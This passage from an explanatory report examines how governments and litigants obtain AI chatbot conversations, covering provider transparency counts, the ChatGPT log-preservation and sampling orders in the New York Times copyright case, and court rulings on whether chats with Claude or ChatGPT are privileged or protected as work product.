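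Courts have not settled whether reverse warrants are lawful. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that a geofence warrant was too general to be valid. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court decided only that obtaining the data was a search, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

### How many demands providers receive

Every six months, OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests, separating requests for the text of chats (content) from requests for other account data.

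| Provider and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months, about elevenfold, and requests for content grew as fast as other requests. The total is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

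Companies don't grant every request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, and 146 of 224 non-content requests. It disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests. OpenAI may be applying the emergency exception strictly, though some requests may have been incomplete or have named people with no account. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received and for 7 of the 20 others. It received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts.

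These tables omit much of what the police learn from chats, because officers often find conversations on a suspect's phone without contacting the provider. In a case TechSpot describes, a Missouri student accused of damaging 17 cars let officers search his phone, and they found ChatGPT messages about the vandalism. Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, said most people agree to such searches. National security demands are also hard to count, because Anthropic reports them a year late and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

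The figures also count only government requests, so they leave out people OpenAI reported on its own initiative, as it would now have reported the Tumbler Ridge shooter. O'Leary promised in the letter to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", and publishing a count of these referrals would be an obvious first step.

### Missed threats and false reports

After eight deaths, it is easy to see why OpenAI might lower its threshold for reporting users to police. The argument against doing so depends on how rare such attackers are among ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) puts the number of users at 800 million a week.

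All the numbers in this example are invented except the total of 800 million users. Suppose one user in a million, or 800 people, is planning serious violence in a given week. An automated filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless users. Human reviewers then check everyone it flags. Under a strict threshold, they report 90% of the dangerous users they check and 1% of the harmless ones. Under a looser threshold, they report 98% and 5%.

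| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses ChatGPT that week | 800 | 799,999,200 |
| Flagged by the filter | 792 | About 800,000 |
| Reported to police, strict threshold | 713 | About 8,000 |
| Reported to police, looser threshold | 776 | About 40,000 |

The filter is very accurate by ordinary standards, yet only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is dangerous. Human review improves this to about one in 12 under the strict threshold. The looser threshold finds 63 more dangerous users but adds about 32,000 harmless ones, or roughly 500 for each additional dangerous user. The ratio is worse if real attackers are rarer than one in a million, and better if reviewers make fewer mistakes, which they might with access to a long chat history.

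Many harmless users would be easy to mistake for dangerous ones. They might include novelists, people frightened by their own thoughts, and a tenant who writes "I could kill my landlord" after a bad week. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing the user's intent.

Whether 500 false reports are acceptable depends partly on how the police respond. A discreet check on whether someone owns a gun does that person little harm, while sending armed officers to the door could be traumatic or even deadly. Too many reports could also cause the police to miss the serious ones. These averages matter less for the Tumbler Ridge account, because reviewers had already examined it and banned the user. They were choosing from a much smaller and more worrying group than everyone the filter had flagged.

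Reporting also changes what people are willing to write. EFF argues that weak privacy protection would discourage people from using chatbots to learn or seek help. It offers plausible examples but no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI chose not to refer self-harm cases to the police because of a similar concern, and someone troubled by violent thoughts may also fear being reported. If that person stops confiding in ChatGPT, the chatbot can't encourage them to get help, and OpenAI's reviewers won't see signs of the violent thoughts.

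## The court order to preserve ChatGPT logs

From 13 May to 26 September 2025, a court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep most of the chats that users deleted from ChatGPT. These users had no part in the case, and people who delete a chat usually expect that nobody can demand it afterwards.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. Other news organisations followed, including the Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. The publishers accuse OpenAI of copying millions of articles to train its models, and of letting ChatGPT repeat parts of them to users. OpenAI argues that training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Users' conversations became evidence because they could show whether ChatGPT had repeated the articles.

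### The order of 13 May 2025

The publishers first asked the court to protect this evidence in January 2025. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers are collectively called in court, OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete, and what law prevented it from doing so. OpenAI cited users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations", but did not commit to keeping anything.

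In May, the publishers returned to the court with figures suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of chats. *Order* (Wang, 2025) then directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". An output log is the record of a user's prompts and the chatbot's answers. The order applied only from that day on, so OpenAI did not have to recover chats it had already erased. It applied even if a user had asked OpenAI to delete a chat or a privacy law might require deletion.

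According to OpenAI's list, which Willison reproduces in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, including temporary chats, and the API for customers without ZDR. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR. OpenAI told the court that it did not control the Enterprise logs. Under the order, the tenant, who has a personal account, could not have erased a chat, but a landlord with an Enterprise account still could have.

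### Why deleted chats might matter

The publishers planned to estimate how often ChatGPT repeats their articles by studying a sample of stored chats. Deletions bias this estimate only if the deleted chats are more or less likely than the others to contain article text. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 of a billion chats contain article text and users delete a tenth of all chats. If they delete at random, about 9,000 of the remaining 900 million chats contain article text, so the rate is unchanged. But if the people who obtained articles delete half of those chats, only 5,000 remain, and a sample would show slightly more than half the true rate.

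In January, Judge Wang raised the possibility that someone might use ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete everything.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, that the deleted ones would add nothing new, and that the publishers were speculating about the deleted conversations before starting to analyse the rest. Wang's second *Order* (2025), dated 16 May, rejected the request but left OpenAI free to ask again. Wang invited both sides to propose limits, or a way to find out whether the deleted chats differed from the others. OpenAI later ran a sampling exercise to test this, but the results are redacted in the public version of the publishers' 2026 court filing.

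OpenAI then appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case. In *Order* (2025), Stein scheduled a hearing for 26 June, and he rejected OpenAI's objections that day. *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

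That is a reasonable guess about some users, but it doesn't show how many, and people also delete chats about their health, debts or marriages. The better argument for the order is that erasure is permanent, while a court can release preserved data later. Keeping the evidence is therefore safer for the lawsuit when the judge doesn't yet know whether it matters. Keeping a random sample of the deleted chats and letting OpenAI erase the rest, though, would have been much less intrusive for users. A sample might have been enough to test the judges' suspicion, since the publishers were already going to rely on one.

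### OpenAI's own terms

OpenAI also argued that the order forced it to abandon "long-standing privacy norms" and weakened the protections its terms had led users to expect. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, Stein answered that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data as part of a legal process, which was what was happening.

The clause is a strong answer to the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise, because the company had promised deletion with an exception and the court order fell under that exception. But someone who read the clause would probably have imagined a court asking for a particular person's chats, and might not have guessed that a dispute about newspaper articles could suspend deletion for nearly everyone with a personal account.

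Other providers' policies contain similar exceptions, which are practically unavoidable because a company's contract with its customers can't excuse it from a court order.

### Why users had little say

OpenAI published its main response for users on 5 June, more than three weeks after the order. The company had to keep the chats that people deleted during those weeks. Users could stop typing sensitive things into ChatGPT, but deleting an existing chat now only moved it into the preserved data.

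At least two users asked to join the case to oppose the order, and Wang turned both down. One had filed for a company without using a lawyer, which federal courts do not allow. The other argued that the order created a mass surveillance programme. Wang replied that it only required a private company to keep data for a lawsuit, and that courts are not law enforcement agencies.

This left OpenAI to argue for its users' privacy while it also had an interest in limiting the evidence against itself. In a letter of 12 November, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Willison draws a more favourable conclusion, noting that a company secretly eager to keep everyone's data would have had little reason to fight the order. OpenAI may well have had both motives, and its own interest in the privacy arguments doesn't make them wrong. But users could not count on OpenAI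 to keep making them if its interests changed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the order by calling for an "AI privilege", comparing a conversation with a chatbot to one with a lawyer or doctor. Such a privilege would protect some chats from disclosure, but it might not give users the right to have them erased.

### What ended in September 2025

On 9 October, Wang approved the two sides' agreement to end the order, in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September. It still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The agreement gives no date for deleting the rest.

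OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts associated with 89 web domains that the publishers had listed. Most look like small news sites, such as worldnewsera.com and breakinglatest.news, though the list also includes the established Indian newspaper Deccan Herald and the social network Parler. The publishers presumably suspected some of these sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite their articles. This part of the agreement applies wherever the user is.

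Suppose the tenant, who lives in the United States and has no connection with those domains, deletes one chat in each of three months. Under its usual rules, OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days.

| Date the tenant deletes the chat | Usual deadline for erasure | What the order required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2025 | 10 May 2025 | Nothing, because OpenAI should already have erased the chat | Should be gone |
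| 10 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | OpenAI had to keep the chat | Still preserved after the October agreement, with no end date |
| 10 October 2025 | 9 November 2025 | Nothing, because the general duty had ended | Should be gone by 9 November |

Whether OpenAI had to keep the first chat depends on which day in April the tenant deleted it. If the tenant had deleted it on 20 April, OpenAI might still have had it on 13 May, and would then have had to keep it. It is also uncertain whether chats deleted in the weeks before 26 September were kept, because the agreement covers only data that OpenAI had already set aside. If the tenant had been in London, OpenAI would no longer have had to preserve the June chat after the October agreement. In all three cases, a de-identified copy already sent for training could survive.

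In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise businesses to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular region, product or group of users. OpenAI and the other parties agreed to such a division in October, separating the data by location and account. If the May order had made a similar division, it would have affected far fewer people.

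### The European right to erasure

Excluding European chats removed a conflict with the GDPR that had existed since May. The GDPR gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company normally has a month to respond.

A company may keep data under an exception for legal obligations, but the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so an American judge's order does not qualify by itself. Another exception allows a company to keep data if necessary "for the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". This one suits OpenAI's position better, because it was defending itself against a claim and the chats were possible evidence.

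It is weakest on necessity. The order covered chats that reproduce Times articles, which are plainly relevant to the claim, but also irrelevant ones, such as a Berlin tenant's question about rent. OpenAI could answer that it had no practical way to separate the two, though the publishers now dispute this. The October agreement also weakens the argument that the European chats were necessary, since the publishers gave them up and continued the case. They may simply have decided that American chats would be enough.

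The Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that US courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, although judges should consider the other country's interests. Wang's two orders in May refer to privacy laws in general but do not weigh the interests of any particular country. For four and a half months, OpenAI therefore risked breaking European law if it complied with the order and being sanctioned in New York if it did not.

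The exclusion depended on where a request came from, not on the user's nationality, so it did not cover a French tourist using ChatGPT in New York. European users with accounts tied to the 89 domains also remained subject to preservation, so the exclusion did not fully resolve the conflict.

### The demand for 20 million chats

While OpenAI was preserving deleted chats, the two sides argued about which stored chats the publishers could read. In May 2025, the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million while reserving the right to ask for more.

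The sample covers chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The demand for a sample therefore affected people who had kept their conversations, not those who had tried to delete them and were affected by the preservation order.

In October, the parties disagreed about what the publishers would receive. The publishers believed OpenAI had agreed to hand over the whole sample once it had removed identifying details. OpenAI maintained that it had agreed only to create a sample that both sides could search for relevant chats. In the memorandum it filed on 10 December, OpenAI (2025) described an alternative in which it would search the sample for agreed terms and for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles, and hand over the chats it found. For the rest, the publishers could use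 classifiers to learn what kinds of things people did with ChatGPT without seeing the text.

The publishers' own expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were related to their content, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million.

On 7 November, Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. Wang refused to reconsider on 3 December, and a day later extended the order to a group of authors also suing OpenAI. Stein upheld the decisions on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that both judges considered even unrelated chats relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what else people use ChatGPT for. Stein also found no rule requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

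The judges had a good point about relevance. If OpenAI wants to tell a jury that people rarely use ChatGPT as a substitute for newspapers, the publishers should be able to check the conversations behind that claim. Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that when one side controls the search tools, the other can't easily tell whether the results are complete. But neither point settles how many chats the publishers needed to read. They could have checked OpenAI's classifiers against a much smaller random sample and run their own searches for article text on OpenAI's premises, as they had already done with its training data.

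Wang also relied on a lawsuit by music publishers against Anthropic, in which the court had ordered Anthropic to produce a full sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to produce that sample, so the court never had to weigh the privacy of Anthropic's users against the publishers' request. If that is right, Anthropic's decision not to resist made it easier for a judge to order OpenAI to disclose its users' chats.

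### How much the safeguards help

Wang thought three safeguards were enough to protect users: reducing the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and keeping them under a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it.

The reduction lowers the risk for any one chat but protects frequent ChatGPT users less. If OpenAI had 40 billion eligible chats and chose at random, each would have a one in 2,000 chance of being sampled. Someone with 1,000 eligible chats would have about a 39% chance of having at least one sampled.

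OpenAI said in sworn declarations that its de-identification process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, confidential source code or a trading strategy. OpenAI also reminded the court that in 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 supposedly anonymous users, and two Times reporters identified one of them from the searches alone.

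Removing enough text to hide who wrote a conversation may also leave too little to show what ChatGPT was doing. OpenAI first produced the sample on 15 December with more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per conversation. It had used an AI tool with extra layers of redaction, and described the result as "intentionally robust". Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, though the publishers complain that it still hides some of their own names and web domains.

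The protective order probably helps users most in practice. Such orders normally stop the recipients from publishing the evidence or using it in other disputes, so the landlord's lawyer could not simply ask the Times for the tenant's chat. But the publishers' lawyers and experts can still read it. OpenAI cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 case about wiretapped telephone calls, in which a federal appeals court held that a protective order was not enough because it did not prevent the first disclosure. Stein thought that case was different because the callers had not known they were being recorded, and the recordings may have been illegal. ChatGPT users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep it.

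OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss. The Times resisted producing its own chat logs from ChatExplorer, a tool that used OpenAI's models, partly by citing the reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' confidential material. Wang refused to make it hand them over. The Times could assert that privilege because it was a party to the case. Some of the 20 million chats may also contain privileged material, such as a lawyer's notes about a client, but the users who wrote them did not know whether their chats were in the sample and had no opportunity to object.

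### Another 88 million

*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reported on 6 January 2026 that the publishers were also asking for sanctions against OpenAI and for access to potentially millions of deleted chats.

On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. They are useful to the publishers because a sample from after the filter could understate how often ChatGPT had repeated protected text.

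The total matches two datasets that the publishers describe in their 2026 motion, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had compiled them for Project Giraffe, its internal work on how often its models repeated copyrighted text. It had gathered the 78 million conversations by June 2023 and had already removed identifying details. OpenAI opposed the request, arguing that the data was incomplete, unrepresentative and irrelevant. In May 2026, it told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the larger dataset among the training data since April 2025.

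| Set of chats | Period | Deleted chats | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats set aside under the preservation order | Deleted between May and September 2025 | Yes | Not settled; no known order to hand them over |
| Sample of 20 million | December 2022 to November 2024 | No | The publishers' and authors' lawyers and experts |
| Further 88 million | Before the filter; 78 million of them by June 2023 | Not stated | The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts, presumably under the same protective order |

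The larger sets also show that a copy of a chat can remain after the user deletes it, even without a court order. If the tenant wrote to ChatGPT in spring 2023 and deleted the conversation in April 2025, the copy in the account should have been erased before Wang's first order. But OpenAI may have kept a de-identified copy for Project Giraffe, and the tenant would have no way to find out whether it had.

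### The request for sanctions

On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs showed "substantial and systematic" use and repetition of their articles. They also want the judge to tell the jury about this finding and order OpenAI to pay their legal costs.

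The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats and nearly all its API logs after the lawsuit began. They say it also compressed tens of billions of other chats for storage, on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. They also allege that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the May 2025 order, and that chats the publishers had selected for the sample disappeared as a result.

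The evidence for that last accusation is mixed. The publishers rely on OpenAI employee Vincent Monaco's April 2026 deposition (formal questioning under oath), but the key answers are blacked out. Wang said in February that there was "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. Yet the October 2025 agreement, which the publishers signed, refers to "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order", so OpenAI must have taken some steps, even if it did not preserve everything it should have.

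The publishers also slightly overstate the damage to the sample. They allege that OpenAI replaced 10% of it, or more than two million chats. By their own account, it replaced "over a million" because of deletions and 731,402 because of a processing error, which appears to be nearer 9%. Their public version doesn't give dates for the deletions. The dates matter because the agreement let OpenAI resume ordinary deletion for most accounts from 26 September. However, OpenAI still had a general duty to preserve evidence, and the chats in the sample were obviously evidence by then.

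The replacements might matter more than one would expect from their number. The publishers argue that the final sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles online to answer a question, and the 88 million older chats contain none.

OpenAI rejects the accusations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and cited the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on discovery. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers its conduct routine for a heavily contested case.

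Under the federal rules, the court's powers depend partly on why the evidence disappeared. If a party loses electronic data it should have kept, the judge may take steps to repair the harm. The judge may tell a jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable only if the judge finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. A separate rule allows sanctions for disobeying a court order without that finding, so the publishers rely on both.

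A company that erases chats at its users' request does not obviously have such an intention. The publishers try to prove this intention by showing that OpenAI misled the court about its technology. In May 2025, Monaco declared that OpenAI had no way to search a large dataset of logs for particular content. The publishers cite Project Giraffe as evidence that it did, since OpenAI had already built tools to compare tens of millions of chats with copyrighted text.

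Both could be partly right. OpenAI might have been able to search a prepared dataset even if it couldn't search tens of billions of compressed logs, which it would first have had to unpack. But the publishers also point out that OpenAI keeps new logs in searchable form for 30 days before compressing or deleting them. They had asked for a search of each month's logs before that happened.

If such a search was practical, OpenAI could have protected both sides' interests by keeping the small number of chats that contained the publishers' articles and erasing the rest, as it had told its users it would. A search for matching words would have missed some evidence, such as close paraphrases, and OpenAI would have had to let the publishers check its method. Even so, far fewer people outside the case would have lost control of their deleted conversations.

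OpenAI and the publishers have so far disagreed about the importance of what the search for copied articles found in the sample of 20 million logs. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted just 24 verbatim reproductions when it asked Stein in September to decide the case without a trial. The publishers emphasised the 10.8 million articles they accuse the companies of taking. A count of exact copies leaves out paraphrases and summaries, and the publishers dispute whether the sample is representative.

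Wang put off a decision on an earlier request for sanctions in March, and neither judge appears to have ruled on the July motion by early December 2026. Stein's latest known order on the logs gave the publishers until 25 November to ask for judgment without a trial on their claims about ChatGPT's answers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits. OpenAI's response is due on 11 December, and the publishers' reply a week later. Until the case ends or the court releases OpenAI from the October agreement, it must keep the chats that Americans and many others deleted in the summer of 2025.

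## United States v. Heppner: a privacy policy used against a claim of privilege

The New York Times needed a court order to see what people had typed into ChatGPT, but prosecutors in the fraud case against Bradley Heppner already had his conversations with Claude, because FBI agents had seized copies at his home. The prosecutors still needed a ruling that they could read them. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that they could, relying partly on the wording of Anthropic's privacy policy.

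Two rules could have stopped the prosecutors. Attorney-client privilege lets a client and a lawyer withhold their confidential communications made for legal advice. US courts separately protect work product, meaning material prepared for litigation, so that each side can prepare its case without the other reading its notes.

### The 31 documents

A grand jury indicted Heppner on 28 October 2025. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings, a publicly traded company, of more than $150 million. Before the indictment, he had received a subpoena, and discussions with the government had made clear that he was the target of its investigation. On his own initiative, he used Claude to write reports on his defence strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make.

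FBI agents arrested Heppner in early November and searched his home under a warrant. They took papers and electronic devices, and this material included about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed privilege. They argued that he had typed information he learned from them into Claude, had made the documents in order to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. But they conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

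The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the court had decided. Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and gave written reasons a week later. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's survey of these cases, mentions that Heppner was later convicted of fraud.

Because agents found the documents in Heppner's house, how long Anthropic stored the chats made no difference. The agents would have found the same copies even if he had deleted every conversation from his account or used a service with zero data retention. Anthropic's privacy policy mattered only as evidence of whether he could have expected the conversations to stay confidential.

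### Which grounds depend on the policy

A person who claims attorney-client privilege must show that a communication was between client and lawyer, that it was confidential, and that its purpose was legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" of these elements.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this alone was enough to defeat the claim of privilege.

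On confidentiality, he noted that Anthropic told users in its policy that it collects their prompts and Claude's answers, uses them for training, and may disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He also cited Judge Stein's similar reasoning about the ChatGPT logs.

Rakoff considered the purpose of the chats a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But no lawyer had told him to use Claude, so Rakoff asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. The prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it had replied that it was not a lawyer. That is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, since people can seek legal advice from a chatbot even if it says it is not a lawyer.

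Rakoff rejected the work-product claim for a different reason. He held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither asked for the documents nor put their strategy into them. He declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision in which a magistrate judge in the same district protected material that a party had prepared without a lawyer's direction.

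| Rakoff's ground | Does it depend on the privacy policy? |
|---|---|
| Claude is not a lawyer | No |
| The conversations were not confidential | Mostly; he also relied on Heppner having written to an outside company's platform |
| Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer | No |
| Heppner gave up any privilege in his lawyers' advice by typing it into Claude | Partly; he held that sharing it with any third party would have the same effect |
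| The documents were not work product | No |

Heppner would therefore have lost even if Anthropic had promised complete secrecy. Rakoff put the fourth ground in a footnote, but it could do the most harm to other people because it covers advice that did come from a lawyer. Heppner's lawyers raised the point only in passing, so the court heard little argument about it.

### The version Rakoff cited

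Rakoff cited the policy that took effect on 19 February 2025. *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research* (Del Pizzo and Singh, 2026) gives the date as 20 February 2026, which must be a mistake because it is three days after the opinion.

That version still required users to opt in before Anthropic could train on their ordinary chats, so it was considerably more protective on training than a reader of the opinion would think. Rakoff wrote that Anthropic uses prompts and answers to "train" Claude, but he did not mention the opt-in requirement. He did not ask whether Heppner had opted in, or whether the exceptions for flagged and reported chats applied.

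It is also unclear whether this version of the policy applied to Heppner's conversations. The opinion places them in 2025, after the subpoena, but gives no dates. Anthropic's change to training by default took effect that autumn, and Wheeler gives 25 September as the new policy's start date. If Heppner wrote to Claude after accepting the new terms, the relevant question would have been whether he had opted out of training. Rakoff did not consider that setting either.

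The disclosure clause supports him better. Anthropic reserved the right to give personal data to authorities at their request or "to assist in investigations", and to third parties in connection with disputes or litigation. It could do so whether or not it trained on the chats.

The policy may have overstated Anthropic's freedom to disclose chats. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it would limit when the company could voluntarily give chats to prosecutors. Rakoff did not discuss the Act. A court that did might read the policy as describing what Anthropic may do where the law permits, which is a weaker reason to find that users have given up confidentiality.

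### Email, cloud storage and the human professional

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) make the main criticism of the ruling, though they accept its result. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, they argue that Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Claude was not a lawyer and that no lawyer had directed Heppner. They object that by going on to consider the privacy policy, he made confidentiality depend on terms that few people read and no user can negotiate.

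Lawyers send privileged letters by email and keep privileged files with cloud companies. The American Bar Association's ethics guidance allows this if lawyers take reasonable steps to protect the information, and it applies the same approach to their use of generative AI. According to Curl and Kshirsagar, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal technology companies have terms similar to Anthropic's. If such terms destroy confidentiality, clients could lose privilege by drafting a letter to their own lawyer in an online word processor.

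They also cite a 2024 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above Rakoff's, which held that Google's terms "did not extinguish" a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in emails as against the government. That case concerned a different legal question, but the ruling makes it harder to treat a disclosure clause as conclusive.

The comparison is less helpful to Heppner himself. Under the bar association's guidance, lawyers should check a supplier's security and choose suitable safeguards, and nothing in the opinion suggests that Heppner took any precautions. But this argument depends on what one user did, so a more careful user could still win.

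Rakoff anticipated the comparison between chatbots and word processors. He replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged, and that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". A client trusts a licensed professional who owes them duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. He took this argument from the legal scholar Ira Robbins's essay "Against an AI Privilege". The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling by comparing the chatbot to a partner in conversation rather than a place to store files.

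This is a good answer to someone who claims that asking Claude for legal advice is like asking a lawyer. It applies less well to the footnote about waiver, the loss of protection through disclosure. Suppose the tenant has a lawyer but speaks little English, and pastes the lawyer's letter into a chatbot to translate it. The tenant already has a trusting relationship with a licensed professional, and the chatbot only helps the tenant understand the letter. Under the footnote, the tenant may still have waived the privilege.

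Someone with more money could hire a human interpreter and keep the privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar put the price of a human legal interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour, and of a forensic accountant at $300 to $500. They fear that, under the ruling, poorer clients will lose a protection that richer ones can buy.

They also accuse Rakoff of treating Claude as software in one part of the opinion and as a third party in another. JD Supra's *Do You Waive Privilege by Using AI?* reports that at the hearing he said the AI should be treated like a "person" for this purpose. His written reasoning doesn't depend on that idea, because Anthropic is a company with employees and receives the text however Claude is classified. But an email provider also receives its users' text, so the argument still depends on how much a provider's access should matter.

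### Warner v. Gilbarco and the different rule for work product

On the day of Rakoff's hearing, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order another chatbot user to hand over documents and information about her use of AI tools (Patti, 2026, *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*). Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing the company Gilbarco over her employment. Gilbarco had demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, including ChatGPT.

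Anthony Patti denied Gilbarco's request for several reasons. Gilbarco had filed it 18 days after the discovery deadline, and the material was either irrelevant or not worth the burden of producing. He added that even if the material were discoverable, Warner could protect it as work product, and that she had not waived this protection by using ChatGPT. Because the request would have failed anyway, his view on waiver carries less weight than if the decision had depended on it.

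Sharing material with an outsider affects the two protections differently. Attorney-client privilege protects a confidence, so a client who voluntarily reveals the communication to an outsider normally loses it. Work product protects one side's preparation from the other side, so a person loses it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it. If the tenant shows a neighbour the lawyer's letter, the privilege is probably gone. But if the tenant shows the neighbour notes for a court hearing, the landlord still can't demand them unless the neighbour was likely to pass them on.

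A privacy policy therefore matters much less to a work-product claim. OpenAI's staff may be able to read a chat, but they are not normally the user's opponents. Patti also called chatbots "tools, not persons", but his conclusion doesn't depend on this. A human helper with no connection to Gilbarco would not have been an adversary either. The reasoning would apply much less well to someone who used ChatGPT to prepare a lawsuit against OpenAI.

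*Warner* and *Heppner* could both be right. In federal civil cases, a written rule protects material that a party or the party's representative prepares for litigation. Rakoff was deciding a criminal case and relied on Second Circuit decisions about lawyers' thinking. Warner also had no lawyer, so she had to do the work that the doctrine protects when a lawyer does it. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) nevertheless calls Rakoff's refusal to protect Heppner's documents as work product surprising.

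### The rulings that followed

On 30 March 2026, Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, disagreed with Rakoff about what a provider's data practices imply. Archie Morgan, who also had no lawyer, was suing a former employer in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). The judge accepted that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect users' data for training and other purposes, but held that this does not end every expectation of privacy or automatically waive protection. She asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all rights to confidentiality. The order also cites research suggesting that people reveal more personal information to a chatbot than to a search engine.

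Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used with his former employer's confidential documents, because he had not shown how the name would reveal his strategy. He also could not put those documents into ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. According to Lee and colleagues, he could use a tool for them only if its provider was contractually barred from training on the material or disclosing it. Morgan's ability to protect his own notes did not depend on the provider's terms.

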